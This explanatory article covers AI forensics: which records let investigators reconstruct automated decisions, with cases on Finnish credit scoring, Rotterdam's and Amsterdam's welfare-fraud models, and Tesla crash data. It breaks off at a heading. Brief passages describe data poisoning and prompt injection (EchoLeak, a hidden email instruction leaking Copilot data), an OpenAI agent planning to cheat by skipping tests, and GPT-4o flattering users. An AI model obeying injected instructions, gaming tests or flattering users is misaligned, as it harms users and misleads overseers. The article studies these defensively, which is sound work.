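# Shared audit and forensic tools for machine learning: how AI decisions are recorded and reconstructed

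## What must be recorded to reconstruct an AI decision

AI forensics is the investigation of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system did, and why, after something has gone wrong. Courts, regulators, insurers and companies need it to decide who is responsible for a harm, and they depend on records that someone chose to keep before the harm occurred. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a developer fits a model to past data and the model then turns new inputs into scores, text or actions. No programmer wrote the rule behind a given result, so an investigator usually can't look it up.

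### One refused loan

In July 2015 a man from a rural part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender Svea Ekonomi turned him down. When he asked why, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first replied that it didn't have to justify the decision, and then that it had relied on a score from an outside credit-scoring service. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman spent more than a year on the case. The man had no payment defaults on file, and nobody had asked about his income. The service had scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. It awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in each group, so men got fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have met the lender's criteria if he had been a woman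 or a Swedish speaker. In spring 2018 a tribunal prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

A regulator who takes up such a complaint will probably ask what information about the applicant went into the score, which version of the scoring system was running that day, what score came out, and whether a cut-off triggered the refusal automatically or an employee decided. The regulator will probably also ask whether a different entry in one field would have changed the result, and whether anyone can show that nobody edited the records after the complaint arrived.

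Lenders can't always explain why they declined an application. In 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending practices, which it denies. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's models recommended approval or refusal. Underwriters could override the models until 2018, but Earnest had no practice for recording the overrides. Employees who declined an applicant by hand chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the factors the models used. If the real reason was missing, they would pick another. Earnest later had a model generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had declined the application, without any insight into that model.

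The settlement shows what one regulator wanted on file. For each application, Earnest must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction, the outcome, any price offered and the loan's later repayment history. It must also keep an inventory of its models, with their training data, their parameters and the dates on which each was in active use. The dates matter because an application record that omits the model version is useful only if someone can look up which model was live at the time. Earnest must keep the documentation of each decision for four years. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2026), found that some credit institutions do not keep even ordinary creditworthiness documents for as long as the credit runs.

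### Shared code, shared schema, shared store

A "centralised" library for such records could be shared code, a shared schema or a shared store. Shared code is software that many organisations install so that they all write their logs with the same tested program. A shared schema is an agreed list of fields, with their meanings and formats, that every record must follow, whoever wrote the software. A shared store is a single place, perhaps run by a regulator, to which organisations send their records.

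Shared code, a common schema and a common store solve different problems. If every Finnish lender had used the same code, each would have saved some engineering work, but a library that lets its users choose what to log guarantees little about what the logs contain. With a common schema, the ombudsman could have asked all lenders how many people without payment defaults they had refused, and compared the answers. A common store would have protected the records from a lender with a reason to get rid of them, but it would also have gathered many people's financial details in one place. Lenders could also agree on a schema and each keep their own records.

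The schema defines what a record must contain. It seems sensible to settle it before the software and the archive, because neither can supply a field that nobody recorded.

### Account, replay and causal finding

How much the schema must hold depends on how much an investigator needs to reconstruct. The simplest reconstruction is an account, which is a dated sequence of what the system received and did. It requires a log, a time-ordered record that a system writes automatically about its own events. The account of a credit score may fit in one row of a table. Accounts of AI agents, in which a language model pursues a task by using other software, need much more. Each request an agent makes to run a program, open a page or use a service is a tool call. The full record of one agent's run, with its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs, is a transcript.

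A replay runs the same system on the same inputs to see whether it does the same thing. Besides the log, this requires somebody to have kept the model, the code that prepares its inputs, and its settings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adds the random seed, the state of any documents and tools that the system consults, the routing of requests between models, and updates on the provider's side. A fixed points table like the Finnish one gives the same score every time, but a chatbot that picks its words partly at random may not, so investigators may have to run it many times. Even then, a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, a hundred faithful replays would still show nothing wrong about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100).

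A causal finding is a tested claim about why the system behaved as it did. One way to test such a claim is to change one thing, hold the rest fixed and see whether the outcome changes. In the Finnish tribunal's case, changing the applicant's gender turned the refusal into an approval. This finding was easy to reach because the scoring method was simple and the ombudsman had learned how it worked, but it didn't explain why men got fewer points. That was a question of provenance, the recorded origin and history of data, a model or an output, and the answer lay in population statistics about defaults. SE-ML's *Provide Audit Trails*, a short note from a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, recommends production logs that link each decision to a model and its training data, and a record of why the team chose that model over others. Without those links, an investigator might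 prove that a field changed the score but not know how it came to be used in the scoring.

### Hashes and custody

Logs mostly serve the people who run a system, while an audit trail is a log kept so that an outsider can check what happened and whether anyone altered the record. The basic tool for detecting alterations is a hash, a short value computed from data that almost certainly changes if the data changes. An investigator who copies a log or a model file records its hash that day, and anyone who computes the same value a year later can be confident that the file is identical. Some logging software links entries in a hash chain, where each entry includes the hash of the one before. A matching hash does not prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it, and it cannot recover an event that the system never logged.

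Investigators keep a chain of custody alongside the hash, which is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. Both work well for files that don't change. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that much AI evidence keeps changing, as staff add documents to the store that a chatbot searches, an agent's memory grows, and administrators change the configuration. An investigator can at best take a snapshot at a known time, and a snapshot taken a week after the incident captures a somewhat different system.

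### Investigating AI, as opposed to investigating with it

Much of the literature uses "AI forensics" to mean the use of AI by police and forensic laboratories, for instance to sort or recover digital evidence. The term can also mean investigating an AI system itself, which is the sense that matters for a refused loan. That sense goes back to *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, in which Baggili and Behzadan (2019) placed the field within digital forensics and defined its subject as digital evidence about failures in systems that use AI. In their view, an investigation should establish what events and conditions led to the failure, whether anyone acted maliciously, who is responsible, whether the failure could have been prevented, and where it took place. They sorted the evidence by what the investigator examines: the training process and its data, the underlying hardware and software (cosmic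 rays can flip bits in memory), the application around the model, and the model itself.

They also tied the field to the Daubert process, which American courts adopted for expert evidence in 1993. A judge considers whether the method has been tested, has a known error rate, has been published and peer reviewed, and is generally accepted by the relevant scientists. The error rate is the difficult criterion for AI, because an investigator who can't open a model may instead study an imitation built from its inputs and outputs. Baggili and Behzadan noted that such replicas are approximate and that a court would need some measure of the uncertainty. Seven years later, Dehghantanha and Homayoun still list this as an open problem.

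Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) object in *FALC* that the founding definition, because it is built around failure, leaves out cases where a criminal used a properly working AI system as a tool. The Finnish loan case also fits the definition poorly. As far as anyone has shown, the scoring service made no error and computed the points its designers intended.

### Three investigators and one failure

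Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise the field by what an investigator can access. White-box access covers the model and its training records, grey-box access covers only the deployment's logs and settings, and black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. They treat these categories as idealised, since a real investigator may have, for example, the model but not its training data.

In their invented running example, a regulated financial advice firm (the deployer, which uses the AI system) gets its AI assistant from a provider, which develops or supplies it. The assistant has standing instructions, a store of documents to search, the customers' history and a tool that executes transactions subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. Someone may have poisoned the examples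 that the provider used to fine-tune the model, corrupted an entry in the document store, or hidden instructions in text that the assistant read (a prompt injection). A model update or a weakness in how the transaction tool checks authorisation could also explain what happened.

The firm, which has grey-box access, collects its logs, prompts, customer histories, tool calls and policy-check records, and freezes a copy of the document store. It finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the policy checks ran as configured. These findings weaken two explanations but don't establish a third, and the paper rates the result as medium confidence. The provider, which has white-box access, preserves the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and applies training-data attribution, a set of methods for estimating which training examples influenced an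 output. The results point to poisoned fine-tuning examples, and the paper rates this finding as high confidence. An outside regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. By the time it asks, the provider has updated the model, and the regulator has no version attestation, which is verifiable, dated proof of which model version and settings produced an output. Using an imitation model, the regulator can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic but can't tell whether the fault was in the original model or in its inputs, and the paper rates this result as low confidence.

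The ranking is plausible, but the "high" looks generous. According to the same paper, attribution methods are often approximate in large models, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce. Another reason for caution comes from the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025, which made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI had everything a white-box investigator could want, but according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the cause was not obvious to the company. It could only suggest that several changes, each apparently beneficial, had combined badly.

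The invented provider is also unusually candid, since it investigates itself and reports its own poisoned data. A provider facing a lawsuit would have strong reason to investigate less thoroughly, and neither the firm nor the regulator could check its work.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an order of volatility, which tells them to collect first whatever will vanish first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a version for AI systems, running from the most fleeting evidence to the most durable:

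1. Accelerator memory: the model's intermediate calculations on specialised chips, which the next request may overwrite.
2. The assembled context window: the full text that the model received, including standing instructions and retrieved documents.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. Host memory: the running state of the serving software and the agent framework.
5. Serving logs: requests, responses and routing decisions.
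6. The store of documents that the system searches.
7. Saved traces of an agent's actions, and its accumulated memory.
8. The model's weights and saved checkpoints.
9. The training data, the training process and their history.

Almost nobody can recover the first of these after the fact, and the next two survive only if logging or network capture was already running. The list is therefore most useful as advice to designers, who can do the most good by recording the context window. If a firm logs its customers' messages but not the documents that the software added to them, it loses the text that would have contained an injected instruction. The main question about serving logs is usually whether they exist at all, and the EU's logging duties bear on that.

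Comparing the list with the three kinds of access reveals a problem that the paper calls the volatility reachability inversion. Evidence close to the incident decays quickly. The weights and training data last and can often explain the most, but they usually stay with the provider. A client who lost money has some messages on a screen, and the firm has its logs. If the cause was a poisoned training set, the proof is in a third party's files, and there is no standard procedure for getting a provider to disclose it.

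How serious this is depends on the cause. If a planted document had misled the assistant, the best evidence would have been the context window, which the firm could have saved itself. A shared schema that required firms to save it would address that case. The schema would not help if the cause were in training data held by a provider, because the injured party would then need the provider's cooperation, legal compulsion or a store outside the provider's control. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and nobody has yet evaluated it across a body of real investigations.

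### What to keep about an agent

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups and ask what information would test each cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent came across. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose sensibly or carry out an action. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive errors" for convenience in analysis and explicitly do not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

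| Category | What to keep | Causes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts | System |
| | User prompts; outside information such as web pages | Contextual |
| | Logs from scaffolding components | System |
| | Reasoning traces, responses and actions; timestamps and identifiers | All three |
| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs, artefacts such as scaffolding code | System |
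| | Version, random seeds and other settings*; access to the model and system* | All three |
| Tool information | Identity and version, permitted actions, instructions, access requirements, stored user data, state, errors | Contextual |

*Investigators need these mainly to reconstruct the incident.

The reasoning traces seem to be the most valuable item to record, because they are relevant to every kind of cause. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping tests, then skipped them. But Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its output. A trace therefore belongs in the account of what happened, but any cause it suggests still has to be tested.

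Tool information is easier to overlook. If an agent uses a web browser, its log may consist of page snapshots, which may not show whether the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The paper recommends that developers record the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it, including, for example, the contents of a shopping cart.

The framework's worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. We can tell from the public advisories that the scaffolding failed to filter the malicious input, and that the model either mistook the instructions for a trusted request or recognised them and complied anyway. Outsiders can't tell which. To find out, an investigator would need the email as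 the system took it in, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the reasoning traces, and the change logs for Microsoft's defences. The example illustrates the framework well but doesn't test it, because the records the framework calls for were never public.

Not every incident report needs all of this information. Ezell and colleagues propose that reports include redacted logs, the exact model version and basic facts about the tools, while developers keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. Investigators can then get the complete logs only if developers still have them. When the paper was written, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose an arrangement with no storage by default. The Finnish ombudsman's inquiry took more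 than a year. Under a 30-day rule, most of the evidence would have been deleted before the inquiry was half finished, unless somebody had ordered a hold. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that developers extend once an investigation looks likely, with longer storage from the outset for riskier uses such as financial decisions.

Much of this amounts to a draft schema, but according to the paper, there is no dedicated, secure infrastructure for organisations to share detailed incident data. The public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary submissions. Adopting the schema would also be voluntary unless the law required it.

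### Which records anyone knows how to analyse

A record is of limited use without a method for drawing conclusions from it. Staeves and colleagues address this with a life-cycle model of AI systems, the Forensic AI Life Cycle. Its seven stages are governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, model integration, deployment, and use. They leave the stages unordered because developers revisit and skip them, and because evidence of a crime in one stage may turn up in another. For each stage, the researchers list the artefacts it leaves, from licences and audit results to training checkpoints and billing records. They then pair artefacts with questions an investigator might ask, and judge whether established forensic methods can obtain and analyse the artefact to answer the question.

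In their judgement, obtaining evidence is seldom the obstacle as long as the investigator has access to the machines, because AI systems are computer programs and leave traces where other programs do. This claim is about technique, so it doesn't contradict the inversion, which concerns who holds the evidence. How well investigators can analyse the evidence varies far more, depending on the question. Established methods can show who was accountable for a process, when abnormal behaviour first appeared, where the data came from, whether someone swapped the model during deployment, and what actions the AI system took. To find malicious changes in a large training set, investigators would have to adapt existing methods for detecting anomalies, which are still too unreliable. They need new methods to establish how training data or settings shaped the resulting model, what a model's purpose and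 capabilities are, whether it memorised particular content, and which input led an AI system to take a particular action.

So for an AI system in use, present methods can produce the account but mostly can't establish the causal finding. Part of the reason is that developers train models largely by trying configurations and keeping what works, so an odd property in a model is poor evidence of anyone's intention. Explainable AI techniques, which try to show how a model reached an output, might help, but nobody has evaluated them for forensic use. Most of them need valid input data that an investigation may not have, and no one has quantified the uncertainty in their results, which leaves those results open to challenge in court.

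Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to begin with governance records, such as audit results and version histories, and to examine the model itself only as a last resort. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, by contrast, consider weights and training data to be often the most revealing evidence. Both could be right, because the weights and data may well contain the explanation even if nobody has a dependable way to extract it. In that case, an injured party who won access to the model would gain less than the ranking of access levels suggests, and a change log with dates might be more useful.

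The classification is based on its authors' judgement, and they expect entries to move as methods mature. They tested the life-cycle model on one investigation, the US National Transportation Safety Board's file on the 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving test car. They found 30 AI-related artefacts in the file and could place all of them in the model. Of these, 26 are governance material, such as driver policies, training procedures and audits, and the other four are sensor data and system outputs from the drive. None comes from data preparation or model development, so the case did not test the model on these two stages, which are among those where they expect investigators to have the most trouble.

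## Re-running Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Until 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Journalists from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained material from the model's development, which was missing from the Uber file. They could run the model themselves, which outsiders can rarely do with a system that has affected people's lives. They published their findings in March 2023.

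About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model, which went into use in 2017, and the city took over development in 2018. The model gave every recipient a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked people by score, and those near the top could expect an investigation, which could include a check of their bank statements or a home visit. The scores determined whom the city investigated, but employees decided what happened to the payments, so *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) is imprecise when it describes the algorithm as one the city used to deny people benefits.

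### How the journalists got the files

Lighthouse sent more than a hundred public records requests in eight European countries, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023). Some agencies sent either documentation or code, but not both. Rotterdam released the source code for training the model, the list of input variables, its own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It withheld the model file, which is the saved result of training and the only part that can compute a score.

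The city argued, as did authorities in the other countries, that fraudsters could use the file to game the system. The journalists replied that people can't easily change most of the characteristics in the model, including age, the most influential one. The city offered to make synthetic data so that they could train a similar model, but that model would have given people somewhat different scores. It also offered to let them run tests in its basement on a computer with no network connection. In September 2022 an independent committee heard the journalists' appeal, and its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later the city agreed to hand over the file.

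Rotterdam disclosed the training data by accident. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city refused to release the data on privacy grounds and instead sent a web page with charts of each variable. The code behind the charts contained the real rows, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. They covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated. Rotterdam confirmed the leak and asked the journalists to delete the data, and they decided to delete it only after publication. The city never released the outcome of each investigation or the reason it had picked each person.

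Of the dozens of cities Lighthouse contacted, only Rotterdam gave this much access. American agencies have been no more open. Feathers reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, asked agencies for validation tests of Fraudcaster, a fraud-detection product. The contracts required such tests, but agencies replied that the results were proprietary or confidential. In Michigan, an automated system wrongly denied tens of thousands of people unemployment benefits, and a lawyer who has represented some of them said he still didn't know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.

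### From one person's data to a score

Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which is made of many small decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's data, and each path through the tests ends in a number. Trees are added one at a time during training, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the previous ones. The model had 500 trees and used 315 input variables.

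*rotterdam risk scores*, a project page by the maker of a public interface to the model, shows the path of a hypothetical person through one of the model's 500 decision trees. She had her first child before the age of 17.5, has lived at her address for less than 4,550 days, and has fewer than 4.5 appointment write-ups with unique results. After further tests, she reaches the value 0.0066. The software then combines the values from all the trees and scales the result to a number between 0 and 1.

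After training, the tests and values are fixed in a file, and scoring involves no randomness. The same row of data follows the same paths and produces the same score, at least in compatible software. A score can therefore be reproduced exactly, as with the Finnish points table.

A replay has to use the row the model received, which can differ a lot from what an employee typed. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the city's software turned a caseworker's general comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so a remark that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as praise. About half the people in the data had a 0 for their native language, and the city didn't know what that 0 meant. A replay still works, because the trees use only the number, but nobody could explain to those people what information about them the model had used.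 A shared schema could have made that explanation possible.

### An invented example

Suppose that a much smaller model has three trees with one test each.

| Test | Value if yes | Value if no |
|---|---|---|
| Younger than 40 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Passed the language requirement | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| More than 60 days of financial problems | +0.20 | −0.10 |

In an invented example, a woman is 34, has not passed the language requirement and has had financial problems for 90 days. Her values add up to 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−s), converts this sum *s* into a score between 0 and 1, which for her is 0.68. The city investigates everyone who scores above 0.65, including her.

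To see whether the language requirement mattered, we change that input to "passed" and keep the rest. The sum falls to 0.35 and the score to 0.59, so the city would not have investigated her. This is a counterfactual test of one decision, the same kind that settled the Finnish loan case. It doesn't single out one reason, however, because changing either of two other inputs alone would also have prevented the investigation. Her score would have been 0.56 if she had been 45, and 0.61 without the financial problems.

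Suppose she passes the language exam a few months after the scoring, and an employee overwrites the old entry in her file. A year later an investigator runs the model on the stored data and gets 0.59. The hash of the model file matches and the calculation is correct, but 0.59 is the score she would have had if she had passed before the scoring. The investigator would probably conclude that the model had not flagged her and start looking for an employee who had.

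If the city had kept the inputs but not the cut-off, the replay would return the correct score, 0.68, without explaining the decision. The model flagged her at a cut-off of 0.65 but not at 0.70.

Rotterdam's procedure made this second problem worse, because the city took the highest-ranked 1,000 to 1,500 people instead of everyone above a fixed score. Whether it investigated someone therefore depended on how everyone else had scored that year. To reconstruct the selection, an investigator would need the whole ranked list, or at least the lowest score that led to an investigation. Braun and colleagues had neither, so they used the top tenth of scores in the training data as their main cut-off and estimated a lower one for the real population. When they gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, just over 26 percent came out as high risk with the first cut-off and nearly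 50 percent with the second.

### What the experiments found

Braun and colleagues ran two kinds of test on the variables. In the first, they scored the real rows and compared groups, such as parents and non-parents. This shows which group the model flags more often, but the gap may come from something else that parents tend to have in common. In the second, they scored copies of the whole dataset that differed in only one variable. For example, they made everyone a parent in one copy and no one a parent in the other, so any difference in the scores had to come from that change.

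Some fields depend on others. A person marked as a parent, for example, must have at least one child. The journalists found more than 130 such dependencies in the city's code and data, so they changed linked fields together. Even so, some of the resulting profiles were improbable, such as a parent over 60 with a young child.

| Characteristic | Comparing real groups | Changing only that characteristic |
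|---|---|---|
| Not having passed the language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Being a parent | Over-represented among high-risk people by a factor of almost 1.7 | By a factor of 1.09 (one child) |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

Most of the gap between parents and non-parents came from other characteristics, such as past relationships. Being a woman raised a person's score, though other characteristics partly hid the effect. Age had a stronger influence than parenthood or gender, and could by itself move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The effects also added up, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. The journalists repeated the tests on synthetic data, in case the model behaved unusually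 on its training data, and mostly got similar results.

These averages can be a poor guide to one person's score. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) follows Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old whom the city investigated in 2021 after the algorithm selected her. She entered her details into the journalists' interface, which started from an imaginary average person with a score of 0.3483. Having no plan to find work raised the score to 0.4174, and 20 years in the same home lowered it to 0.3891. Living outside central Rotterdam raised it above 0.4 again. Changing the gender from male to female then raised it to 0.5123, an increase apparently several times the average effect of gender. Trees can put men and women on different branches with different later tests, so the same change can affect one person's score much more than another's. Her final score was 0.643.

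Ceelie's session showed how the model works but did not replay her case. She entered the details herself, and any field she left alone kept its average value. A replay would have needed the row of data the city stored in 2021.

The journalists gave Rotterdam three weeks to respond to their methods and results. The city accepted the overall findings of bias and said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model, and it had come to see the language variables as an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. Its code included a test for whether certain groups were over-represented among high scorers. The city said it had never run that test, though it had run similar checks. After suspending the model, it chose people for investigation at random.

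### What the replay could not settle

The experiments show how one model version's scores respond to changes in the data. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and the journalists obtained the file for the version used in 2020 and 2021. They found that 70 percent of its variables matched those of the 2017–2018 model. Reconstructing the score of someone investigated in 2018 would require an older file.

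The model could have given young people higher scores because they break the rules more often, but Braun and colleagues couldn't check this without the outcomes, which the city withheld. The city's internal evaluation found the model 50 percent more accurate than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed one of the city's performance charts, called it "essentially random guessing". These judgements don't fit together well, since a 50 percent improvement would be useful to an investigations department. The training data seem to me a better reason to doubt the scores. Only 52 of the 12,707 people in the data were under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, yet age was the most influential variable. The data also came partly from anonymous tips and from campaigns against particular groups, so the model may have reproduced old suspicions.

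A replay also can't show what officials did with a score. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said that employees always assessed the people whom the algorithm flagged, and decided themselves whether to remove benefits. The algorithm accounted for at most a third of the people investigated each year. The Pulitzer Center article describes a man, under the pseudonym Oran, whom the city began investigating in 2018. The files he eventually obtained showed that the city had picked him as part of a group of single men. They also put his risk score in the top 15 percent, so an investigator with only the model and his data could easily have concluded that the score was the reason. A field recording how the city selected each person would have shown the actual reason without a replay.

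### Amsterdam lets outsiders test

Lighthouse asked Amsterdam for similar material in January 2023, and the city complied straight away. Its model, Smart Check, was still in development and was meant to replace the employee who decides which new welfare applications need investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model as an "explainable boosting machine", a type designed to show people how each input contributes to the score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, left out gender and nationality, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Because this cut-off was fixed and documented, a replay in Amsterdam would avoid one of the obstacles found in Rotterdam.

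Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them on its own computers. It returned totals of correct and mistaken flags for each group. These included results from real applications, so the journalists could examine how often the model was wrong, which they couldn't do in Rotterdam. The model counted as wrong when it disagreed with an employee about whether an application deserved investigation, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

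The first version of Amsterdam's model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data, and most of that gap disappeared. It then tried the model on live applications in 2023, nearly 1,600 of them according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had hoped for fewer, and was barely better than employees at finding applications that needed investigating. Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023.

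The journalists had the model, the code and the results by group, so they could say what happened, but nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. Chance may partly explain the reversal, because there were so few applications.

The arrangement required trust, because the city could in principle have sent back invented numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign of this. A more practical problem was that Amsterdam couldn't fully reproduce its own analysis, because it could not recreate the original split of its data into training and test sets. Developers usually split such data at random, so they can repeat the split only if they saved the random seed or a list of the rows. Amsterdam was about as cooperative as an outside tester could hope for, but it lacked such records, which would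 have taken almost no effort to keep. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms, but it holds descriptions of the algorithms and no records of individual decisions. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check lists the data sources and the steps at which employees review the result, but gives no cut-off. The entry was last changed in September 2025 and still states that the model selects applications better than an employee does, which the pilot's results did not support. It dates the pilot to April to July 2023, while Lighthouse gives June to August.

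### What a refused person is owed

People who want to challenge an automated score rarely have a newsroom to help them, but in the European Union they have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out how far one of these rights goes. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

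An Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. So that she could check the accuracy of this information, the company would also have had to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that material, she could more or less have reproduced her own score.

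The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain to her, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty. A national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is the counterfactual test from the invented example. The company would also have to explain why the suspiciously good score differed from the result of the actual profiling. A separate part of the same article lets her see the personal data behind the decision and check it for errors.

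This is probably more useful to most people than a model file. But when a company explains a refusal by naming a change to the input that would have reversed it, there may be several such changes, as in the example. The company could mention the one that sounds least objectionable, and the applicant would have trouble noticing.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected anything further. Under the ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also held that EU law does not permit an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A regulator or judge might therefore be able to replay a score even when the applicant can't.

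The right to an explanation covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Welfare screening may fall outside it. Rotterdam said that employees assessed everyone its model flagged, and Amsterdam gave the same reason in its register entry for saying that Smart Check involved no automated decision-making. A recipient in either city could still ask for her personal data, which is how Oran obtained his scores, but the city might dispute that it owed her an explanation of her scores.

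## Crash data in the Tesla Autopilot trial and the rules for vehicle recorders

Investigators can't re-run a fatal crash the way journalists re-ran Rotterdam's model, so they depend on the data the car stored at the time. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a crash in Florida, the car had stored a lot of data, but the two sides disputed at length whether anyone still had it.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers the car and controls its speed, and Tesla's manuals warn drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. McGee bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour, according to ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site relaying an American report. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe (Insurance Journal, *Digging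 Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case*, 2025). Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the Tahoe. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

### The collision snapshot

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of data called a collision snapshot. Alan Moore, a mechanical engineer whom the plaintiffs hired to recover data from the Autopilot computer, gave the evidence for this. He testified that the car received an acknowledgement of the upload and then "unlinked" its own copy (Electrek, 2025). On most computers, unlinking a file removes the entry that lets software find it, but the contents stay in storage until something overwrites them. Someone browsing the car's files would probably not have found the snapshot, but a specialist with a full copy of the memory could still recover it.

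Tesla told the plaintiffs that the data they asked for didn't exist. Their lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had a following online for recovering data from damaged Teslas. According to a Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData (2025), he plugged in a flash drive holding a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's contents while the lawyers watched in a Starbucks near Miami airport. Within minutes he found the key data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

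This is good evidence that Tesla had the file in 2019, but weaker evidence that the people who answered the plaintiffs' requests knew about it, since a large company can hold a file that its lawyers fail to find. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* quotes Tesla's side as thankful that the data turned up, because it was "an amazingly helpful piece of information". Angulo and the dead woman's sister believe Tesla deceived them. In interviews that The Spokesman-Review printed, they said they had turned down a confidential settlement worth a lot of money and wanted the public to know what the company had done.

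Electrek, whose article is openly hostile to Tesla, also reports that four weeks after the crash, a Tesla lawyer scripted the homicide investigator's request for evidence. If that is right, it may matter more than the unlinked file, because an officer who relies on the manufacturer to word his request is unlikely to ask for a record he has never heard of.

The plaintiffs were also lucky that the computer still existed. Insurers often write off badly damaged cars, which may then be scrapped. Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal, advises Tesla owners to tell their insurer to hold the car until someone has worked out what happened, which leaves the owner to start the chain of custody.

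### What the data showed

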